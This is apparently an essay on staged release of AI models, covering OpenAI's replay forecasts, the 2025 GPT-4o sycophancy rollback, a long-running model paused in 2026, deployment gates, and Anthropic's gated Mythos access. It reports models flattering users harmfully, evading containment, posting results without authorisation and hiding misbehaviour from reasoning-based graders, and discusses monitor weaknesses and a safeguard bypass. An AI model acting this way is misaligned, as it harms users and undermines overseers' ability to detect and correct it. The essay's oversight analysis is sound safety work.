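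More recent results are less reassuring. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI gives this comparison less weight because several models had produced the original traffic. It also found that reasoning about grading and monitoring was almost equally common in replay and in real use. But GPT-5.6 Sol showed awareness in only 2.8% of the same tasks, so newer models may be getting better at noticing simulated tools.

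In that replay, Astra took actions that a user would strongly object to in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed awareness of being tested. However, the grader relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from misbehaviour that the grader missed.

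### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay recent ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these through each of three models. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. With WildChat, the researchers also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons; guessing would be right 50% of the time.

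Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the rate seen in real use. An outside group could therefore have found this fault with public data if it had access to the model and was looking for the behaviour. Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks as for other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so little of the sample resembles an agent's work.

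Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 in the main study, a difference small enough to be due to chance. WildChat is therefore good enough for a rough check of a company's claims about ordinary chat. But an auditor would still need OpenAI's cooperation to test a model before release or to confirm how often it misbehaved afterwards.

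### What replay cannot find

OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Even a behaviour that occurs at exactly that rate has a 37% chance of never appearing in 200,000 replayed messages. At that rate, a service answering a billion messages a day would produce 5,000 such failures each day. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

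Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble and then correcting for oversampling them. This could reveal rarer failures, much as Jones and colleagues' extrapolation from the riskiest queries does. It would not help with failures that arise only in requests nobody has made yet. If a new model can manage a bank account and the old one could not, the old conversations will contain few realistic examples of people trusting a model with their money. Replay also can't show how people's habits will change as they learn what the new model is good at.

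The new model writes only one reply in each conversation, and the user never answers it. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Simulating several turns might still help with harms that build up over time. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional dependence three times as often as forecast, though the error could also have arisen because the replay environment didn't accurately reproduce real use.

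### Replay in chat and shadow mode in cars

Replay is much easier for a chatbot than for a car. A text conversation is a nearly complete record of what the model received, so OpenAI can feed it to every new version in a data centre. Tesla can upload only a small part of what its cars record, so it has to run each new version in the cars. But conversations can be very personal, so OpenAI has to remove identifying information before replaying them.

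Judging a single reply is also less misleading than judging a single steering command. A grader can detect a fabricated fact in a reply without knowing what the user did next, but a small steering error looks harmless until similar errors compound. Users can also object to a chatbot's reply before the next one, whereas a driverless car makes many decisions per second. OpenAI's grader assesses the reply itself, so a difference from the old model is not automatically a fault. A simple tally of disagreements with a human driver would count every difference as one.

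Much of this advantage disappears with agents. A coding agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone looks at the result, and an early mistake can affect all the later ones. Each replay also starts from a situation that the old model helped create, just as shadow mode always starts from a car that a human has kept in its lane.

OpenAI also stated in advance what it expected to happen and then published how wrong it was, which Tesla has not done with its claims about shadow mode. Tesla could do this for false alarms in emergency braking by publishing a forecast from shadow mode, then the actual rate once some cars had the feature switched on.

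OpenAI has not kept this up consistently, though. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, included forecasts for the model, but OpenAI warned that the method was experimental and its estimates sometimes significantly biased. OpenAI acknowledged that by July it had changed the simulation too much to fairly compare those forecasts with what happened, and promised to make such checks a priority. It also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour when used by employees had increased by about as much as a replay of internal coding tasks had indicated, but gave no figures for the comparison.

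The alignment section of the GPT-6 Astra card, published in September, does not appear to include a check of the GPT-5.6 forecasts for ChatGPT. OpenAI could keep each version of the simulation and its graders until it has checked the forecasts they produced. An outside auditor could then run the same graders on a sample of later conversations.

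## Limited use at OpenAI: a ChatGPT update in 2025 and a long-running model in 2026

A replay can't show how people respond to a new model. A developer has to let people use the model to learn that, but can limit the harm by starting with a small group. OpenAI has described two such trials in some detail. In April 2025 it tried an update to ChatGPT on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. It then released the update to everyone and withdrew it within days. In 2026 it gave staff limited use of a model built for long tasks, discovered failures that its tests had missed, and paused the model.

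### An update that users liked

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, in the year after its launch in May 2024. Each update involves reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, OpenAI scores them on several measures called reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

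For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the changes together had probably weakened the company's main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as tailoring answers to look preferable to the people judging them, rather than improving them.

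Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and personality. It also ran safety tests, which dealt mostly with malicious users but included questions about subjects such as suicide. Experts spent time talking to the model, a step that employees call "vibe checks". Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those of other users.

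The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the update. Some of the experts felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, though several were mainly concerned about its tone and style. Employees had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI chose to go by the users' approval rather than the experts' impressions.

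OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. ChatGPT was flattering people, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which credits Bloomberg, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

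### Why the ratings could not reveal the harm

In most product trials, people who have a bad experience give bad ratings. Flattery tends to raise ratings even when it harms the person who gives them. Suppose that one rated reply in 100 goes to somebody with a harmful plan. The old model argues against the plan and gets a thumbs-up 40% of the time, while the new one endorses it and gets a thumbs-up 90% of the time. On all other replies, approval rises from 80% to 82%. The overall approval rates are then

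old model: 0.99 × 80% + 0.01 × 40% = 79.6%

new model: 0.99 × 82% + 0.01 × 90% = 82.1%.

The new model looks 2.5 percentage points better, and a fifth of that improvement comes from the harmful replies.

A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The flattery was common enough to become obvious within a weekend, unlike the fault that ended Cruise's service, which was rare enough to stay hidden for 5 million miles. The trial had probably already produced plenty of examples, but they showed up in the ratings as successes.

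The ratings were also a poor independent check because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn them. Higher approval showed that the training had worked, but it was weak evidence that the replies were better for users.

Usage data has a similar weakness, since people who come to depend on a flattering chatbot will probably use it more. This kind of harm may also take weeks to develop. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

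It is less obvious why the full release revealed in three days what the trial had not. One likely reason is that OpenAI judged the trial by averages, while users of the released version described problems in words and could compare examples with each other. A trial user who gets an oddly enthusiastic answer has few other users to compare it with.

OpenAI also moved quickly from a small share of users to all of them, and only then spent two days watching for problems. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If OpenAI had paused for a few days at 5% of users (25 million people) and read what they wrote about the update, it would probably have seen the same complaints while exposing a twentieth as many people.

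### What OpenAI changed after the rollback

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B test looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to ask volunteers to try some models in an "alpha" phase before release.

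Volunteers can describe what bothers them, so they are more useful than a thumbs-up count for discovering a new kind of problem. They are less useful for estimating how much harm it would do because, like Tesla's early testers, they aren't typical users. People who sign up to look for faults are probably harder to flatter than someone who turns to ChatGPT alone for advice about a divorce.

The most important change is the extra weight given to expert testers. Their warning in April was vague, and a company that cancelled an update whenever someone felt uneasy would release very little. But instead of either releasing or cancelling the update, OpenAI would have done better to spend a few days testing their concern, for instance by presenting both versions with several hundred bad ideas and counting how many each endorsed. OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance and models that mirror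 their users, but had not made this research part of its release process.

Tests for these harms are still imperfect, as OpenAI's low forecast of emotional dependence for GPT-5.4 showed a year later.

Outsiders could see the faulty behaviour once OpenAI released the update, but they could not check the trial. OpenAI did not say in either account how many people took part, how long the trial lasted or how much participants' ratings rose. The programmer Willison (2025), who had called the first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good engineering report on an outage. In the second account, OpenAI was frank about how it made its decision, which matters more here than the missing figures because the company had received a warning and overruled it.

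### The long-running model

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. It let staff use the model on a limited basis and monitored what happened.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that, while working on tasks, the model sometimes got around restrictions meant to contain it and took actions its users had not authorised. In one case, it posted results on a public website. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, so the company paused access.

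Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. Persistence makes a large difference even if a model is no better at each attempt. Suppose a restriction stops 99.9% of attempts to get past it, and each attempt is independent. A model that gives up after one attempt will get through 0.1% of the time. After 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

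1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

A test that ends after ten attempts would have a 1% chance of revealing the weakness. Tests designed for short tasks can therefore make a restriction look strong when it is too weak for a model that works for days.

Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and gave users a clearer view of what the model had done. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the new model to remember them better.

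The most important new safeguard was a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI's older controls mostly judged one action at a time, so they could miss a series of acceptable-looking steps that led to something nobody would have approved. When the monitor detects a possible attempt by the model to evade a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

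Such a monitor is difficult to tune. If it wrongly flagged one action in 1,000, it would interrupt about 63% of sessions lasting 1,000 actions, by the same calculation as before. OpenAI said it had deliberately made the first version cautious and was now reducing unnecessary interruptions. Leaving the decision to the user alone also seems risky, because the user wants the task finished and may get used to dismissing false alarms.

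To check the safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be of low severity. The company then restored limited access and, over the several weeks to 20 July, saw no serious evasion of the safeguards.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. OpenAI did not publish how many situations it recreated or what share of the unwanted actions the monitor caught. It also tested the safeguards on failures it already knew about, and Waymo's freeway fixes show that passing such tests can guarantee little. The weeks without a serious evasion are hard to interpret without the number of sessions. By the rule of three, 300 clean sessions would be compatible with a serious evasion rate as high as one session in 100.

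Still, the 2026 trial succeeded where the 2025 ChatGPT trial had failed, partly because staff could compare the model's actions with explicit restrictions. If a model posts something publicly after a user has told it not to, staff can identify the violation from the log even if the user is pleased with the work. In 2025, OpenAI had no comparable rule for how much agreement was too much.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, and an objection

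OpenAI argued that the episode supported iterative deployment, its term for releasing models in steps and using what it learns from each to improve the next. "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", it wrote, so developers should combine tests with limited, monitored use and be ready to pause or reverse it.

The first half of this argument is convincing. OpenAI's tests missed the problem in both 2025 and 2026, and it is hard to see how a company could test for every behaviour that nobody has yet observed. Whether the second half holds depends on what the developer does with the information. The 2026 pause is good evidence on this point because it had real drawbacks for OpenAI. An employee who writes under the name roon pointed out that the company had withdrawn a "well loved system" at some detriment to its own research.

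Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing a candid report, but objected that OpenAI had not dealt with the cause. He thought the model put completing its task above following its instructions and its users' obvious wishes. He thought better memory might help a little, but doubted that the model had simply forgotten the restrictions. He wanted to hear that the model now rarely attempted such actions, but OpenAI had mainly reported that its monitor caught more of the attempts.

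Mowshowitz accepts that gradual deployment can work if a developer uses it to find and correct the underlying problem. If the developer only patches each new failure, he writes, "you are sitting on a time bomb". A more capable model will find gaps that the patches don't cover, and training a model against the failures people notice may teach it to hide them. He suggests that the right response might be to abandon the training run and start again, but acknowledges that this currently looks like an unreasonably high bar.

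OpenAI reported some progress on the cause, writing that improving the model's results on the new tests had led to safer behaviour in actual use and that the model now kept to its instructions for longer. But it gave no figures, so Mowshowitz's main complaint still applies. If a model attempts 100 forbidden actions a week and the monitor catches 99, one gets through. If better training cut the attempts to ten, the same monitor would miss only one every ten weeks. The total number of attempts, including those the monitor blocks, would show whether the model itself had improved.

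The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), however, argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that further investment in controlling models is likely to achieve more than further investment in alignment (training models to behave as their developers intend). They note that companies have often failed to use controls that already exist. This is a good reason to improve controls first, since a company can install a known safeguard in weeks and nobody yet knows how to guarantee a model's motives.

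The disagreement is mostly about how long controls will be enough. Mowshowitz thinks developers have been very lucky that models make their misbehaviour so easy to see. OpenAI later found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. This supports that concern, because a small trial gives no warning of failures that its monitors cannot detect.

### Exposure inside the laboratory

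Staff use can expose more people to harm than the few employees who use the model, because the model can also harm people who never use it. If 500 engineers use a model to write the software behind ChatGPT, a fault it introduces could affect hundreds of millions of people.

Some effects also cannot be reversed. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its long-running model had posted, but other people had already seen them, and at least six later record entries in a public programming contest cited them. This did no apparent harm and could even be called a contribution. But if the model had posted customers' data or a company secret, deleting the post would not have undone the damage.

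Testing a model before staff use it can also put outsiders at risk if the test is not fully sealed. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that during 2026, models at several laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, reached real outside systems in tests that were meant to be sealed.

A model can be more dangerous in testing than after release. Developers sometimes reduce a model's safeguards to measure everything it can do, as OpenAI did in its internal cybersecurity tests, according to the company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A model in testing may also not yet have been trained to refuse dangerous requests. So exposure to harm does not always rise as a rollout reaches more users.

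Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and testing, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September, leading AI companies were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. The total is hard to interpret because an "incident" could be anything from a blocked request to a real intrusion, but it is far too large for staff to investigate each case closely by hand.

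### The gates of November 2026

OpenAI responded first by tightening its research systems. In August it restricted network access and permissions and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star", and it does not yet know how to do it rigorously.

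On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, staff use and release. A model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. The table summarises the two reviews as described in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Gate | What changes | Checks beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| From research to staff use | The model leaves its isolated environment and can reach the internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure | Tests for particular failures, such as evading safety restrictions; replays of past coding tasks; tests of how easily OpenAI can monitor the model |
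| From staff use to release | Many more people use the model, and some try to misuse it | Further safety tests; automated attacks on the safeguards; a published safety report; a review of warnings from staff use; for the most capable models, tests by outsiders |

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, OpenAI replaces isolation with a combination of alignment, monitoring and filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. It monitors all use of frontier models at this stage and looks especially for signs that a model is sending confidential data out of the company. After release, it also investigates suspicious accounts and offers some of its strongest abilities only to approved outsiders.

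These gates correct a weakness of the older approach, which focused mostly on the decision to release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required safeguards during development only for models that reached its highest level of risk, Critical. The new gates also require reviewers to look at warnings from staff use before they approve a release. That would be particularly useful for a model like the long-running one, whose failures appeared only in use.

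A gate is of limited help if the developer cannot quickly stop a model that goes wrong after passing it. In September a research model gained limited access to the internet during training. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. A central system can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This removes the technical delay, but somebody still has to give the order, and most of the delay in September came after a person had begun the review.

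OpenAI does not appear to have published the scores a model needs to pass either gate. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. So the people who decide have a commercial interest in proceeding, as they do at Waymo and Tesla. Stricter tests alone would not have prevented the release of the 2025 ChatGPT update, because the company had a warning and chose to go ahead.

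Outside assessors may make such choices harder to defend. Two days before it described the gates, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. With access to internal records, the assessors could count how often models used by staff still try to get around their restrictions, including the attempts that monitors block. OpenAI does not appear to have published that number.

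## Vetted access to powerful models: from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

A developer can give a few approved outsiders access to a model after staff have used it but before general release. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, which could write passable news stories. Anthropic did it in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Both companies wanted to give other people time to prepare. The benefit depends on how people use that time and how long the developer can restrict access.

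### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. The versions ranged from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI published the other three in order of size, in May, August and November.

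*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and four research partners studied in those nine months. Researchers at Cornell University had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times story and picked the most readable results. Readers found those from the second-smallest version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two largest versions about 75% of the time, close to the score for real articles. At the Middlebury Institute, researchers trained GPT-2 further on writing from extremist ideologies, and it soon produced text consistent with each one. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the largest version's writing with about 95% accuracy, though some ways of generating text made detection harder.

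OpenAI also monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It saw some discussion of misusing GPT-2 and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone was carrying them out. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that skilled criminals and governments are much harder to observe. The monitoring also provided limited evidence about the largest version, because the public had only weaker versions until November.

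Meanwhile, a group at Brown University published a similar model. OpenAI concluded that motivated people could replicate its results even if it withheld the largest version.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. Without human guidance, the model found nearly all of the flaws that Anthropic described in detail, and it often worked out how to exploit them.

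Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in free use. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, also a launch partner, offered the model only to customers on an allow-list. AWS gave priority to companies and open-source maintainers whose software affects hundreds of millions of people, according to its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

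Anthropic said it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs before releasing it more widely. The table shows how access then grew. The sources for the August step and the last step, both from Anthropic, are *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) and *Claude Mythos 5.2*, respectively.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What Anthropic required first |
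|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations, to Mythos Preview | An important role in building or maintaining software |
| 2 June | About 150 more | The same, plus meeting Anthropic's security requirements |
| 9 June | The public, to Fable 5; existing partners, to Mythos 5 | For Fable 5, safeguards that Anthropic considered strong enough |
| 1 July | The public again, after a suspension | A new safeguard, and the end of US export controls |
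| 21 August | Business customers, to scans by Mythos 5 | A tool that returns only findings and suggested patches |
| 6 October | Security teams that apply, in three tiers | Verification of the applicant |
| November | Vetted security teams and life scientists, to Mythos 5.2 | Verification of the applicant |

The organisations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

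As of December 2026, Anthropic still divides access to its strongest models this way. The public can use Fable 5.2, and approved organisations can use Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions.

### The safeguards behind Fable 5

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the company and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop" the necessary safeguards. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards it called "robust enough for a general release".

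In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the problem, so a real improvement is plausible. But it did not say which result changed its mind that week, and it had not announced beforehand what result would be good enough. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the safeguards met a standard set in advance or Anthropic settled for the best it had.

The safeguards rely mainly on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and replies. If a classifier detects a request about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers block many harmless requests too. It reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered them.

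Before the launch, testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to carry out a wide range of forbidden tasks. A programme that paid outsiders to find one produced none in over 1,000 hours. If each hour is an independent trial, the rule of three still allows for as many as one universal jailbreak per 333 hours, or about eight weeks of one person's full-time work. A criminal group could easily put in that much work. The UK's AI Security Institute also made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test, which seems more informative than the 1,000 hours without one. Anthropic accepted that somebody would probably find one eventually, but hoped to make the search slow and expensive enough that it could detect attackers before they succeeded.

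### Three days of general release

Researchers at Amazon soon found a narrower way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June, three days after the launch, barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

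Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that applying this standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but it also reported that researchers at the US government's AI testing centre had tried the safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

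Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Its order had also cut off the vetted defenders using Mythos 5, although the bypass concerned Fable 5. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, but many other partners were still waiting at the end of June. Anthropic's other models remained available throughout.

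The episode supports releasing models in steps, since outside researchers found a weakness within days and Anthropic could withdraw the model. But Anthropic had expanded access from about 200 organisations to the general public in a single step. It could have first offered Fable 5, with its safeguards on, to a random sample of ordinary customers for a few weeks.

### How many flaws people fixed

By 22 May, Mythos Preview's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first *Project Glasswing* update (2026). Using Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not appear to have published how many of the 10,000 flaws have been fixed.

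More information is public about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the May totals for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
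| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled from 6% to 12%. But the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled, because Anthropic sent between six and seven new reports for every flaw maintainers patched. At the rate they patched flaws during those five months, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

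In May, Anthropic said there were few patches partly because maintainers conventionally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. That no longer explains why flaws reported early remain unpatched. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still be unpatched.

The actual situation is probably somewhat better than these figures indicate. Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them, and it sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some of those flaws may not be real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also notes that the company removed many duplicates from its November totals, and the May total may have included some.

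Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

A patch protects people only once they install it, and until then it can show attackers where the flaw is. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Every flaw the programme makes public therefore puts people who are slow to update at greater risk until they install the patch.

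### What vetted users can teach a developer

Anthropic put preparation first among the three purposes of staging. It wanted defenders to fix flaws before other people had a model that could find them. It also said in the model's system card that its findings would inform later releases and their safeguards.

Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had reported in open-source software and rated high or critical. They confirmed that 91% were real but only 62% were high or critical, so the model was much better at finding flaws than at judging their severity. Anthropic also learned that finding flaws was no longer the slow part of security work, and began shifting its support towards reporting and patching them.

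Anthropic could learn very little about its safeguards from the partners' work, because the partners were doing the kind of work the safeguards are supposed to block. They were also chosen for being trustworthy, a selection effect like the one among Tesla's careful early testers. Seeing how a bank asks for help finding holes in its own software gives little idea of how a thief would disguise the same request.

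Anthropic learned about hostile use mainly in other ways. In April it released Opus 4.7, a weaker model, to the public with new cyber safeguards, partly to see how they worked in real use. It also hired people to attack the safeguards. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping business customers' conversations for 30 days to study new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests.

Opus 4.7, the weaker public model, was a sensible intermediate stage because a failure of its safeguards would have done less damage. But attackers also had less reason to try hard to break those safeguards, so their lack of success would not show that Fable 5's safeguards could withstand a more determined attempt.

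The August release restricts what the model will do for users as well as who can use it. Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches, but cannot have it write an exploit. This gives many more defenders some of the benefit. A dishonest customer might still submit somebody else's open-source code to find its flaws, so Anthropic also has to detect that kind of abuse.

### How well the boundary held

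Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, describes how a few members of a private group on the chat service Discord worked out where the model was located online. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also used leaked information about the company's past practices. The group was still using the model two weeks later. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group had access before the US government's cybersecurity agency did.

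The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cybersecurity work, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its own systems were affected. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* attributed the incident to granting access through contractors' systems without strong enough technical controls.

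David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Suppose that 50 organisations each let 100 people use a model, and that each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.9999^5,000 ≈ 39%.

With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one leak rises to 86%. Anthropic's security requirements for the June group may have lowered the risk per person. But even if they cut it by three quarters at the 150 new organisations, the chance would still be about 58%.

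Lindner also inferred that China must already have broken in. That is possible, but a contractor guessing a web address is weak evidence of it. The incident more clearly shows that a developer should expect leaks and plan to detect them quickly. Anthropic had apparently not cut off this group's access by the time Bloomberg reported on it.

A leak of this kind is at least partly reversible, because the model stays on the developer's computers. Anthropic could cut off the group's access, just as it could switch off Fable 5 on 12 June, but it could not have taken back any knowledge of flaws that the group had already gained.

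OpenAI had no such option with GPT-2 because it had published the weights, the complete set of parameters. Anyone who downloaded them could keep the model permanently and retrain it, for example on extremist writing. A developer can also lose control of weights before it means to publish them. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Publishing the weights of a model like Mythos should therefore require much stronger evidence than offering it online.

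Even without a leak, restricting a model can stop working if competitors release similarly capable ones. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on a test of cyberattack skills in Anthropic's own comparison, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, which Mythos 5.2 had since replaced. The comparison is rough because the two companies' models faced different tasks. OpenAI also vets the people who get its least restricted cyber models, so attackers did not automatically gain the same ability. But how much time defenders have now depends on the least careful company with such a model, which Anthropic does not control.

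### Marketing and concentrated advantage

Some critics doubted that Mythos Preview was as dangerous as Anthropic suggested. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that the model was better than others at finding flaws. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, spoke of "fear-based marketing", though OpenAI adopted a similar system of vetted access. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the announcement had elements of a publicity stunt and compared it to OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2.

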